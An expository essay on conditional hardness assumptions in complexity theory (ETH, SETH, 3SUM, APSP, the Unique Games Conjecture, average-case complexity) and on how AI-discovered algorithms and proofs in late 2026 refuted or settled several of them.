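P ≠ NP would make some problems hard to approximate as well as to solve exactly. In 1974 Sahni and Gonzalez showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can always find a tour through n cities that is at most k times as long as the shortest, for any fixed k. They reduced from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a road network has a tour that visits every city once and uses only existing roads. They set the distance between two cities to 1 if a road joins them and kn otherwise. With ten cities and k = 100, the shortest tour has length 10 if it can keep to the roads and at least 1,009 if it cannot. A program that always came within a factor of 100 would return a tour of length at most 1,000 in the first case, so it would tell the two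 cases apart.

Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT could still have an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps, which is far fewer than exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, rules this out. It is the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

Under this assumption, the size of a translation becomes critical. A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables can have up to 1,293,600 different clauses with three variables each. The reduction above turns a formula of that size into a graph of 3,880,800 nodes. Even an independent set method that took only 2^(N/1000) steps on N nodes would need about 2^3,881 steps on this graph, compared with 2^100 for trying every setting of the formula's variables.

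*Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, 2001) removed this obstacle with an algorithm that replaces any 3-SAT formula on n variables with at most 2^(εn) formulas, for any chosen ε > 0, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. The algorithm branches on what overlapping clauses share, such as the x in "x or y or z" and "x or v or w". Setting x to true removes both clauses, and setting it to false shortens them. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new formulas is. Under ETH, independent set therefore takes exponential time in the number of nodes.

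Finding k mutual friends among n people by trying every group of k takes about n^k steps. *Computational Complexity* explains that if ETH holds, no method can reduce the exponent to a negligible fraction of k.

### Quadratic time for edit distance

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which satisfiability on n variables cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In other words, no method beats exhaustive search by the same constant factor in the exponent for all fixed clause lengths. SETH implies ETH, which implies that P differs from NP.

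SETH was especially useful for problems that already have polynomial-time methods. Ryan Williams made the connection in 2005 through the orthogonal vectors problem of finding two lists of bits with no 1 in the same place:

1. Split a formula's n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) settings.
2. For each setting, write a list with one bit per clause. The bit is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.
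3. Look for a list from the first half and a list from the second that have no 1 in the same place. Together, their settings satisfy every clause.

With 40 variables, each half gives about a million lists, so there are 2^40 pairs to compare, as many as there are settings of all 40 variables. A method that took N^1.9 steps on N lists would need only about 2^38 steps. For n variables and any fixed clause length, it would take about 2^(0.95n) steps, which would refute SETH.

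In *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, Backurs and Indyk (2014) extended this argument to edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. They cite an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes this way would take about 95 years.

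Their reduction translates each bit into a string of four symbols. The translation depends on whether the bit comes from the first list or the second. The entries in this table are the edit distances between the resulting strings:

| | Second bit 0: 0011 | Second bit 1: 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit 0: 0111 | 1 | 1 |
| First bit 1: 0001 | 1 | 3 |

The strings for two bits in the same place are at distance 3 if both bits are 1, and at distance 1 otherwise. Long runs of other symbols keep these strings lined up, so for two lists of d bits the distances add up to d, plus 2 for each place where both lists have a 1.

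The reduction then joins the translations of all the lists into two long strings, whose edit distance is a sum over many pairs. A pair with many shared 1s could add enough to this sum to offset the smaller distance of a pair with none. To prevent this, Backurs and Indyk added a second way of lining up each pair, which takes the same number of edits however many 1s the pair shares. Every pair that shares a 1 then has the same distance, and a pair that shares no 1s has a smaller distance. The total falls below a certain threshold exactly when some pair shares no 1s.

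A method that computed edit distance in n^(2−δ) steps for some fixed δ > 0 would therefore refute SETH.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Other assumptions concern problems that can be solved in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP gives no information about them. Vassilevska Williams describes two such assumptions in *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given integers add up to zero. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm solves this problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0.

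Many hardness results in geometry depend on this hypothesis. One simple example is deciding whether three of n points lie on a straight line. 3SUM reduces to this problem by turning each number a into the point (a, a³), because three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. The numbers −5, 2 and 3 become (−5, −125), (2, 8) and (3, 27), which lie on a line with slope 19. A faster method for the points would therefore give a faster method for 3SUM.

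The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of nodes in a network of n nodes. Textbook methods take about n³ steps, and the APSP hypothesis is that no method takes only n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, list several problems that are equivalent to APSP, meaning that either all of them can be solved faster than n³ by a fixed power of n or none can. They include finding the second shortest route between two places and finding the edits with the lowest total weight that turn one labelled tree into another, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

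The reductions behind such results may call the supposed fast method many times, as long as the total time, including all the calls, is less than the textbook time by a factor of a fixed power of n.

### Limits of approximation

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns lists of equations modulo a prime q, such as x − y = 3. If all the equations on a list can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because fixing one variable determines every variable linked to it. In Johnson's version, the conjecture is that, for any small ε > 0 and a suitable q, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish lists where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold together from lists where at most a fraction ε can. For ε = 0.01, these fractions are 99% and 1%.

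The conjecture asserts that a reduction exists, whereas ETH asserts a lower bound. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes how OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026 by constructing a reduction from 3-SAT. To conclude that no fast method can tell the two kinds of list apart, one must also assume that P differs from NP.

With both premises, theorists could show that some simple approximation methods are the best possible. One example is vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few nodes as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. Simple methods find a set at most twice the minimum size, and if both premises hold, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor. Under the same premises, the best polynomial-time guarantee for dividing nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them is about 87.8% of the maximum.

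A recent example concerns MAX SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Setting the variables by coin toss satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, and Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better ratio for such clauses unless P equals NP. A coin toss is less likely to satisfy a clause with only one variable, so it was unclear whether 7/8 was achievable with clauses of all lengths. In *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT*, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee 7/8, or even 0.8734, if the Unique Games Conjecture holds and P differs from NP. OpenAI's proof removes the need to assume the conjecture, but the result still depends on P differing from NP.

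### One-way functions

Cryptography needs one-way functions, which an efficient program can compute but for which no efficient program can find an input that produces a given output, except in a negligible share of cases. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows an efficient method for ordinary computers to recover the primes. One-way functions exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do, so they too can exist only if P differs from NP. Nobody has proved that they must exist if P differs from NP, because a cipher must be hard to break for typical keys and not just for the worst ones.

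In letters to the US National Security Agency in 1955, the mathematician John Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, finding the key takes time exponential in its length. Johnson points out that this would imply P ≠ NP. Nash did not expect anyone to prove his conjecture. His proposed cipher turned out to be easy to break, so even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee that a particular cipher is secure.

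Much of modern cryptography consists of conditional theorems. *Magic To Do* (2016), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P = NP, describes them as promises of seemingly magical abilities if certain hardness assumptions are correct. The post criticizes the theorems for not explaining what about the world would make those assumptions true.

### What makes an assumption credible

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a text from about 2024 in which Gasarch gives the usual reasons for believing these assumptions. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find faster methods, which Gasarch calls worth noting but "not mathematical evidence".

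Failed attempts to find faster algorithms are stronger evidence of hardness when many problems are equivalent, as NP-complete problems are. Gasarch counts around 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number equivalent to APSP. Still, the people who worked on them may all have overlooked the same idea.

Gasarch finds the Cook–Levin theorem more persuasive than the failures to find fast algorithms. The theorem covers every problem in NP, a class defined without reference to satisfiability, whereas a list of equivalent problems contains only those that somebody has studied and linked together. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would therefore have enormous consequences. Gasarch writes, "Darn! There is no Cook-Levin-type theorem for 3SUM," and adds that the same is true of APSP and ETH.

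Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that 3-SAT is complete for SNP, a large subclass of NP defined by the logical form of its problems, under reductions that preserve subexponential running time. An algorithm that refuted ETH would therefore solve every problem in SNP in time subexponential in the length of the solution.

There were also unconditional lower bounds for restricted methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite one of order n³ for APSP methods that only compare path lengths, and one of order n² for 3SUM methods that only test sums of three numbers at a time. Like the sorting bound, these bounds did not cover methods that use other operations.

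Researchers did not trust all the assumptions equally. Vassilevska Williams wrote that it would not be too surprising if SETH were false. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (2022) proposed a weaker assumption, that at least one of SETH, the 3SUM hypothesis and the APSP hypothesis is true. In March 2026, *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) still described the three as "believable core assumptions". In October, AI systems showed that all three were false, which meant the weaker assumption was false too.

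### The dispute over edit distance

In August 2015 a news article reported Backurs and Indyk's theorem under the headline "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist". Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, objected in an editorial the following year. He called the implication from SETH "a very nice result" but thought that even the paper's title, with the words "unless SETH is false", suggested that nobody should expect SETH to be false. The only evidence for SETH was that no one had found a good enough algorithm.

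Vardi called this a "moral hazard" because people who get used to making assumptions find it easier to make stronger ones. He also noted that most progress in complexity theory over the previous 40 years had come from clever new algorithms, and said he would bet on better upper bounds rather than better lower bounds.

Lance Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists have to rely on assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds. He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture. But he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, so they were still evidence that algorithms for problems such as edit distance would be extremely hard to improve.

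Fortnow thought Vardi's real complaint was about the press, and was willing to accept some inaccuracy if it got the public interested. Ryan Williams disagreed in the comments, warning that inaccurate coverage could lead to a "Theory Winter", like the slumps that followed inflated promises about AI. In his experience, non-scientists were most fascinated by the way reductions connect so many different problems.

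Fortnow was right that assumptions nobody can prove can still guide research, but that doesn't justify leaving them out of a headline. Vardi won his bet on SETH ten years later. Backurs and Indyk's implication still holds, but it no longer gives any reason to believe that the faster method "doesn't exist".

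## What happens to conditional results when the assumption is settled

Refuting an assumption doesn't necessarily refute the conclusions drawn from it. If SETH is false, edit distance may still need quadratic time. Whether a conclusion is refuted too depends mainly on whether reductions between its problem and the assumption's problem run in both directions or only in one.

In October and November 2026, AI systems refuted four standard hardness assumptions. They also proved two conjectures on which other conditional results relied.

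### 3SUM and shortest paths

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it. Their versions take on the order of n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP, compared with n² and n³ for the textbook methods.

Older reductions turn both problems into a counting task, which we can picture with N people, N jobs and a much shorter list of D skills. For certain pairs of a person and a job, we count how many of the job's required skills the person has. Suppose we want the counts for N²/√D of the N² pairs. Checking each skill for each of these pairs takes N²√D steps, while fast matrix multiplication finds all N² counts in slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is fewer than it would take to write down all N² counts.

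It follows a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 but skips every branch of the calculation that isn't needed for the wanted counts. This would save little with most fast methods, but Coppersmith's uses an identity of Arnold Schönhage's that lets the wanted counts share most of their remaining branches.

Researchers reduced 3SUM and APSP to the counting task to show that the task was hard, and many specialists came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. When a faster algorithm for the task was found, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

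The improvement is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², and only when n reaches 2^1250 is it half of n². Alman and Vassilevska Williams also call the constant factors "enormous". Others soon found different methods. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomized algorithm for 3SUM and extends it to finding k numbers that add up to zero, for every odd k.

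### How the satisfiability algorithms work

Later in October, two algorithms refuted ETH, and with it SETH. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of one on 16 October, without human input, and produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. OpenAI announced its own algorithm on 26 October. Both algorithms solve satisfiability for any fixed clause length in 2^(O(n · log log n/√(log n))) steps, which ETH had ruled out.

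Both algorithms count the solutions, and the count can be written as a sum. Each clause gets a factor that is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of all the factors is 1 for every setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other. Adding up these products over all 2^n settings gives the number of solutions. Exhaustive search computes this sum one setting at a time.

Doing the calculation in a good order can make it much faster. Suppose the variables form three blocks x, y and z of ten variables each, and no clause involves both x and z. The count is then the sum of f(x, y) · g(y, z) over about a billion settings. But for each of the 1,024 settings of y, a program can add up f over all x, add up g over all z, and multiply the two totals. This takes about two million additions.

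In most formulas the clauses are so interconnected that no single order helps much. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) shows a way around this for a related problem. Given n people and a list of trios who work well together, the problem is to count the groups of four in which every trio is on the list. The answer is the sum of A(x, y, z) · B(x, y, w) · C(x, z, w) · D(y, z, w) over all x, y, z and w, divided by 24, where all four tables record the same list. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas had proved that a broad family of methods, which combine the tables in one fixed order, needs at least on the order of n⁴ steps, about as many as trying every group.

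The new algorithm uses different orders for different parts of the sum. Divide the possible values of y into two halves, and do the same for z. Everything else being fixed, the sum has four terms:

U₁₁V₁₁ + U₁₂V₁₂ + U₂₁V₂₁ + U₂₂V₂₂

Here U is the product of the entries from A and B, V is the product of those from C and D, and the two subscripts give the halves that contain y and z. The algorithm then does the following:

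1. Swap V₁₂ and V₂₁. To make up for the change, add the correction (U₁₂ − U₂₁)(V₁₂ − V₂₁). If the four U's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the four V's are 5, 6, 7, 8, the original sum is 70. The swapped sum is 69, and the correction is 1.
2. Merge terms. After the swap, U₁₁V₁₁ and U₁₂V₂₁ contain the same entries of B and C, and so do the other two terms. Each pair becomes a single term whose table entries are small matrices. With the correction, there are now three terms instead of four.
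3. Repeat this on each of the three terms, which makes the tables shorter and the matrices larger.
4. Evaluate each final term in the cheaper of two orders. One combines A with B and C with D, and the other combines B with C and D with A.

The growing matrices cancel most of the time saved, but fast matrix multiplication leaves a small gain. The total is on the order of n^3.99999 steps.

Fischer explains that Anthropic's satisfiability algorithm also rewrites a count as a sum of positive and negative terms, chooses an order for each term, and recurses. OpenAI's algorithm uses a similar idea. Simpler proofs soon appeared. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass's proof is only 18 pages long.

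### A refutation that changes nothing in practice

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm differs from exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound is exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The simpler version in the main text is exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

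ETH is still false, because it is a claim about how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit. But nobody can solve any formula faster as a result. For short clauses, older methods already improve somewhat on exhaustive search, and they remain the better choice for any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

Szeider's threshold applies to OpenAI's algorithm, not to satisfiability itself. Another algorithm could become useful much sooner, but the refutation doesn't show whether such an algorithm exists.

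### Which conclusions survived

A conclusion is false if its problem reduces back to the problem that turned out to be easier. Finding the second shortest route and comparing labelled trees are equivalent to APSP, so both now have methods that beat n³ by a fixed power of n. The conclusion that independent set takes exponential time in the number of nodes is also false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set and vertex cover among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms.

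Other conclusions have lost their support without being disproved. 3SUM reduces to finding three points on a line, but nobody knows a reduction in the opposite direction. A faster method for 3SUM therefore gives no faster method for finding the three points, and whether one exists is an open question.

The same happens with many network problems whose solution must be connected. *Monotone Local Search* points out that the natural way to write connectedness as clauses uses about n log n variables for n nodes. This makes the new algorithms' exponent larger than n, so they don't help here.

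Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with Stearns and Hunt's weaker 1990 hypothesis, under which many lower bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a problem of size N, where N is about s^b. The hypothesis then rules out solving the problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The table gives three examples.

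| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under the 1990 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| 3-SAT with n variables, for formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Choosing one node from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all are linked | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The reduction to formulas without crossing lines squares the size, so the exponent is near 1/2. The last row shows a loss. ETH ruled out a method that solves the grid problem in 2^k steps, but the older hypothesis does not, because it does not distinguish between exponents that differ only by logarithmic factors. Brunner and colleagues contrast how much survives with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

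*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) replaces ETH with an assumption about problems such as finding k mutual friends among n people. This assumption implies that no algorithm can find them in f(k) · n^c steps with the same exponent c for every k.

The hardness of edit distance also still has some support. Ryan Williams reduced satisfiability to orthogonal vectors, and Backurs and Indyk later reduced orthogonal vectors to edit distance. The new algorithms apply only to clauses of fixed length, but Williams's reduction uses one bit per clause, however long the clause is. It therefore works just as well from the weaker assumption that, when clauses can be any length, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues note that this assumption is still open.

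One could split long clauses into short ones and run the new algorithm, but each split adds a variable. A formula with 100 variables and 10,000 clauses of ten literals each would then have 70,100 variables. Ignoring constants, the algorithm's bound would be about 2^70,000 steps, compared with 2^100 for trying every setting of the original variables.

The conjecture that orthogonal vectors needs roughly n² steps is open too. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) says that the satisfiability algorithms aren't known to give a faster method. It also shows that the unconditional bound of n^(2−ε) gates for circuits with a fixed number of layers holds even when each vector has only (log n)^c bits, for a large enough constant c.

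There are other routes to the quadratic bound for edit distance:

- *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015) starts from satisfiability for much more expressive descriptions than lists of clauses, including circuits whose depth is a negligible fraction of n. A method for edit distance that took n^(2−ε) steps would beat exhaustive search for those as well.
- *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) obtains the bound from a hypothesis about clauses whose length grows with log n.

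However, in November Fischer used the algorithm for groups of four and its generalizations to refute the Hyperclique Hypothesis, another assumption behind some lower bounds for orthogonal vectors.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be true

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture removed one of the two premises behind many hardness results. Those results now depend only on the assumption that P differs from NP.

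One result that depends on the conjecture is the limit of about 87.8% on guarantees for dividing nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Without the conjecture, researchers could only rule out guarantees above 16/17, or about 94.1% (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

Experts had not been able to rely on failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm as evidence that the problem was hard. There was already a subexponential-time algorithm for distinguishing the two kinds of equation list, and some researchers hoped that a more powerful optimization method would refute the conjecture.

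The other example is a conditional result that a problem is *easy*. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that relied on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread among the possible remainders on division by a fixed number. To test an odd number n, the program halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It then picks a base a, computes the remainder of a^d on division by n, and keeps squaring and taking the remainder until the exponent of a reaches (n − 1)/2. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1.

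For n = 91, d is 45 and there is only one remainder to check. Dividing 2^45 by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, so 91 cannot be prime. With base 9, the remainder is 1, and the test would not detect that 91 = 7 · 13. Miller needed the hypothesis to show that for every composite number, some small base proves it composite. A later theorem by Eric Bach shows that checking bases up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which is fewer than a million bases for a number of 1,000 bits.

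Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002, by a different method and without any unproved assumption, that testing for primes is in P. When Anthropic proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Miller's test became unconditional too, but the problem was already known to be easy. In practice, programs usually try a few random bases, a method that has a tiny chance of error and does not depend on the hypothesis.

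### P versus NP

Many of the remaining results depend on P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026. A proof that P equals NP would make their conclusions false, but it might have little practical effect. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that such a proof would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". The proof might not supply a method, or might supply one as slow as OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm.

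After ETH was refuted, Aaronson lowered his odds that P differs from NP from about 32:1 to 19:1. The drop was modest because ETH was a much stronger claim and the new algorithms are very far from polynomial time.

Experts disagree more about when a proof will come. On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". OpenAI had just proved that matrix multiplication needs more than n² steps, a result Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

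Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon. A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. Anyone confident that AI will fail would therefore have to be confident that people would have failed for centuries.

Patrick's point is a good reason not to be sure that a proof is decades away, though the recent algebraic lower bounds are only weak evidence that it is near.

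### Failed attempts as evidence

Gasarch had cited failed attempts to refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses and ETH as a reason to believe them. On the blog Computational Complexity, he now puts his record at "1-for-4", with the Unique Games Conjecture as the one success.

Floyd and Warshall published their n³ methods for shortest paths in 1962, and for 64 years nobody improved on them by a fixed power of n. Yet the main ingredients of the new algorithm had been available since the early 1980s, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities. Those attempts showed that particular combinations of known ideas didn't work, which is much weaker than showing that none would.

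Some more specific evidence did point the right way. 3SUM can be solved with n(log n)² comparisons between sums of a few input numbers, up to a constant factor, if no other steps are counted. Both "yes" and "no" answers to 3SUM also have proofs that a machine can check in about n^1.5 steps. No such results were known for satisfiability or orthogonal vectors, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested that refuting the hypotheses about those problems might require other techniques. The refutation of SETH did use other techniques, but it came within weeks.

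The record also exaggerates how often hardness assumptions are wrong, because lower bounds are much easier to refute than to prove. Even if most such assumptions were true, most of those that were settled could turn out to be false. The theorem that VP and VNP differ and the lower bound for matrix multiplication are exceptions. Many researchers had expected matrix multiplication to be easier than it is. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, but it is 9/4.

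The four refuted assumptions were also unusually exact, much more so than P ≠ NP. The 3SUM hypothesis, for example, ruled out even an algorithm with a running-time exponent of 1.9992. Decades of failure to find faster algorithms are better evidence for the weaker claim that no dramatically faster method is within easy reach, and the new algorithms are consistent with that claim.

But failed attempts also reflect the abilities of whoever made them. Anthropic's model found its satisfiability algorithm after writing roughly ten million words, in less than three weeks if it started after the 3SUM result. Gasarch now suggests less exact assumptions, such as that 3SUM cannot be solved in n^(1.5−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. He adds that this one could serve at least until AI finds an O(n^1.499999) algorithm for 3SUM.

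## Average inputs and single finite problems

Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables to check chip designs and software. The NP-completeness of satisfiability doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the worst case.

Most practical programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The program sets one variable at a time and works out what follows. Suppose it sets a to true in a formula that contains "not a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". The first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third, so the program adds the clause "not a" to the formula. With 100 variables, this rules out 2^99 settings at once. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH will ever beat this method.

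Yet the same method fails on some tiny formulas. One states that 11 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 10 holes. It has 110 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and 561 clauses. Every clause the program learns follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution, which combines "x or y" and "not x or z" into "y or z". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of resolution steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes.

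Impagliazzo (1995) argued in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that an NP-completeness result can be "relatively meaningless" as a guide to difficulty in real life. One NP-complete problem may be easy on most inputs that come up in practice, while another may be hard.

### What "easy on average" means

A polynomial mean running time doesn't work as the definition of "fast on average", because whether the mean is polynomial can depend on the type of machine, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity*. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2^n. For n = 100, the mean is about 10,001 steps. Moving the algorithm to a different type of machine might square each running time. The slow input would then take 2^200 steps, raising the mean to about 10³⁰. The median doesn't work either, since an algorithm could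 have a low median and still take exponential time on 30% of inputs.

Leonid Levin's 1986 definition avoids both problems. An algorithm is efficient on average if, for some polynomial p and some c > 0, the probability that an input of length n takes more than T steps is at most p(n)/T^c. The algorithm may therefore run for a very long time on some inputs, provided they are correspondingly rare. In the example, the bad input has probability 2^−100 and takes 2^200 steps, so the algorithm qualifies with c = 1/2.

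The definition also depends on how the inputs are chosen. Allowing any distribution would gain nothing, because under some distribution an algorithm that is efficient on average yields one that is efficient on every input. Theorists therefore usually consider only distributions that a fast program can sample from. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if one particular NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, every problem in NP is easy on average for every such distribution. The problem is to decide whether a given guessing machine accepts a given input within t steps. Bogdanov and Trevisan call it "somewhat artificial" and note that nobody had found a way to apply the theory to natural problems.

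### Impagliazzo's five worlds

As a schoolboy, Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have embarrassed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost immediately. Impagliazzo imagines that the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must later show the class an answer that they can check. Whether Grouse can do this depends on which of five worlds they live in.

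| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | Gauss can find any answer that the class can check |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but all are easy on average | Finding a problem that takes Gauss a day might take Grouse a week |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse can stump Gauss, but can't solve the problem either |
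| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Grouse can stump Gauss and then present the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Grouse and another pupil can agree on a problem and its answer while Gauss listens |

Impagliazzo points out that Heuristica may be less useful in practice than Algorithmica, because the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes one second to think up, it takes two seconds to solve. The second has then taken three seconds to think up, and takes six to solve. These times triple with every problem, so the twentieth takes more than 70 years to solve.

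Nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds. In 1995 Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real one, but warned that people trusted public-key cryptography because they knew of no good way to break it.

Researchers have made some progress toward ruling out a version of Heuristica for the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains NP, and its problems may combine any fixed number of "there is" and "for every" conditions. One example is deciding whether there is a circuit with s gates that gives the right output for every input. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps in the worst case. Ruling out this version of Heuristica would require reducing that bound to a polynomial.

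*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy is equivalent to proving that a fast method for an approximate version of a certain problem would give a fast method for a stricter version. The problem is to decide whether a short program can print a given string within t steps, when programs may query an oracle for problems in the hierarchy. The approximate version is required to reject a string only if no such program prints it even with much more time, say t³ steps. The stricter version must reject it if no such program prints it within t steps plus a polynomial in the string's length. Goldberg and colleagues also construct an oracle under which the approximate version is easy and the stricter one is hard, so no relativizing proof can show that a fast method for one gives a fast method for the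 other.

### When random inputs are as hard as the worst

For some problems, theorists have proved that random inputs are about as hard as the worst ones. Most of these problems involve lattices. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, often in hundreds of dimensions, made up of all the whole-number combinations of some given vectors. Finding a short vector in a lattice seems to be hard.

The corresponding average-case problem is to take random numbers modulo q and find small whole-number multipliers, not all zero, that make the products add up to 0 modulo q. For 14, 59, 73 and 92 modulo 101, the multipliers 2, 0, 1 and 0 work because 2 · 14 + 73 = 101. Nobody knows a fast method when the same multipliers must satisfy hundreds of such equations at once.

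In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that a method that works on random inputs of this kind could find fairly short vectors in *every* lattice. Later versions of the reduction work roughly as follows:

1. Divide space into identical cells, using the lattice vectors found so far. Choose many random vectors that are short, but long enough that each ends at a nearly random place within a cell.
2. Divide each cell into a grid with q steps along every side, and write down the grid position where each vector ends. These positions are random numbers modulo q, whatever the original lattice was.
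3. Use the average-case method to find small multipliers that make the positions add up to 0 modulo q.
4. Multiply the random vectors by these numbers and add them up, correcting for rounding. The result is a lattice vector, and it is short because the random vectors and the multipliers are small.
5. Repeat with the shorter vectors until they stop improving.

Cryptographers use such problems because a random key is as hard to break as the worst-case lattice problem. But that lattice problem is probably not NP-complete. Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, note that both its "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a machine can check quickly. If an NP-complete problem had this property, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt.

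Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2003 that a large family of similar reductions, the non-adaptive ones, almost certainly cannot work for an NP-complete problem. A non-adaptive reduction fixes all its queries to the average-case method before it receives any answers.

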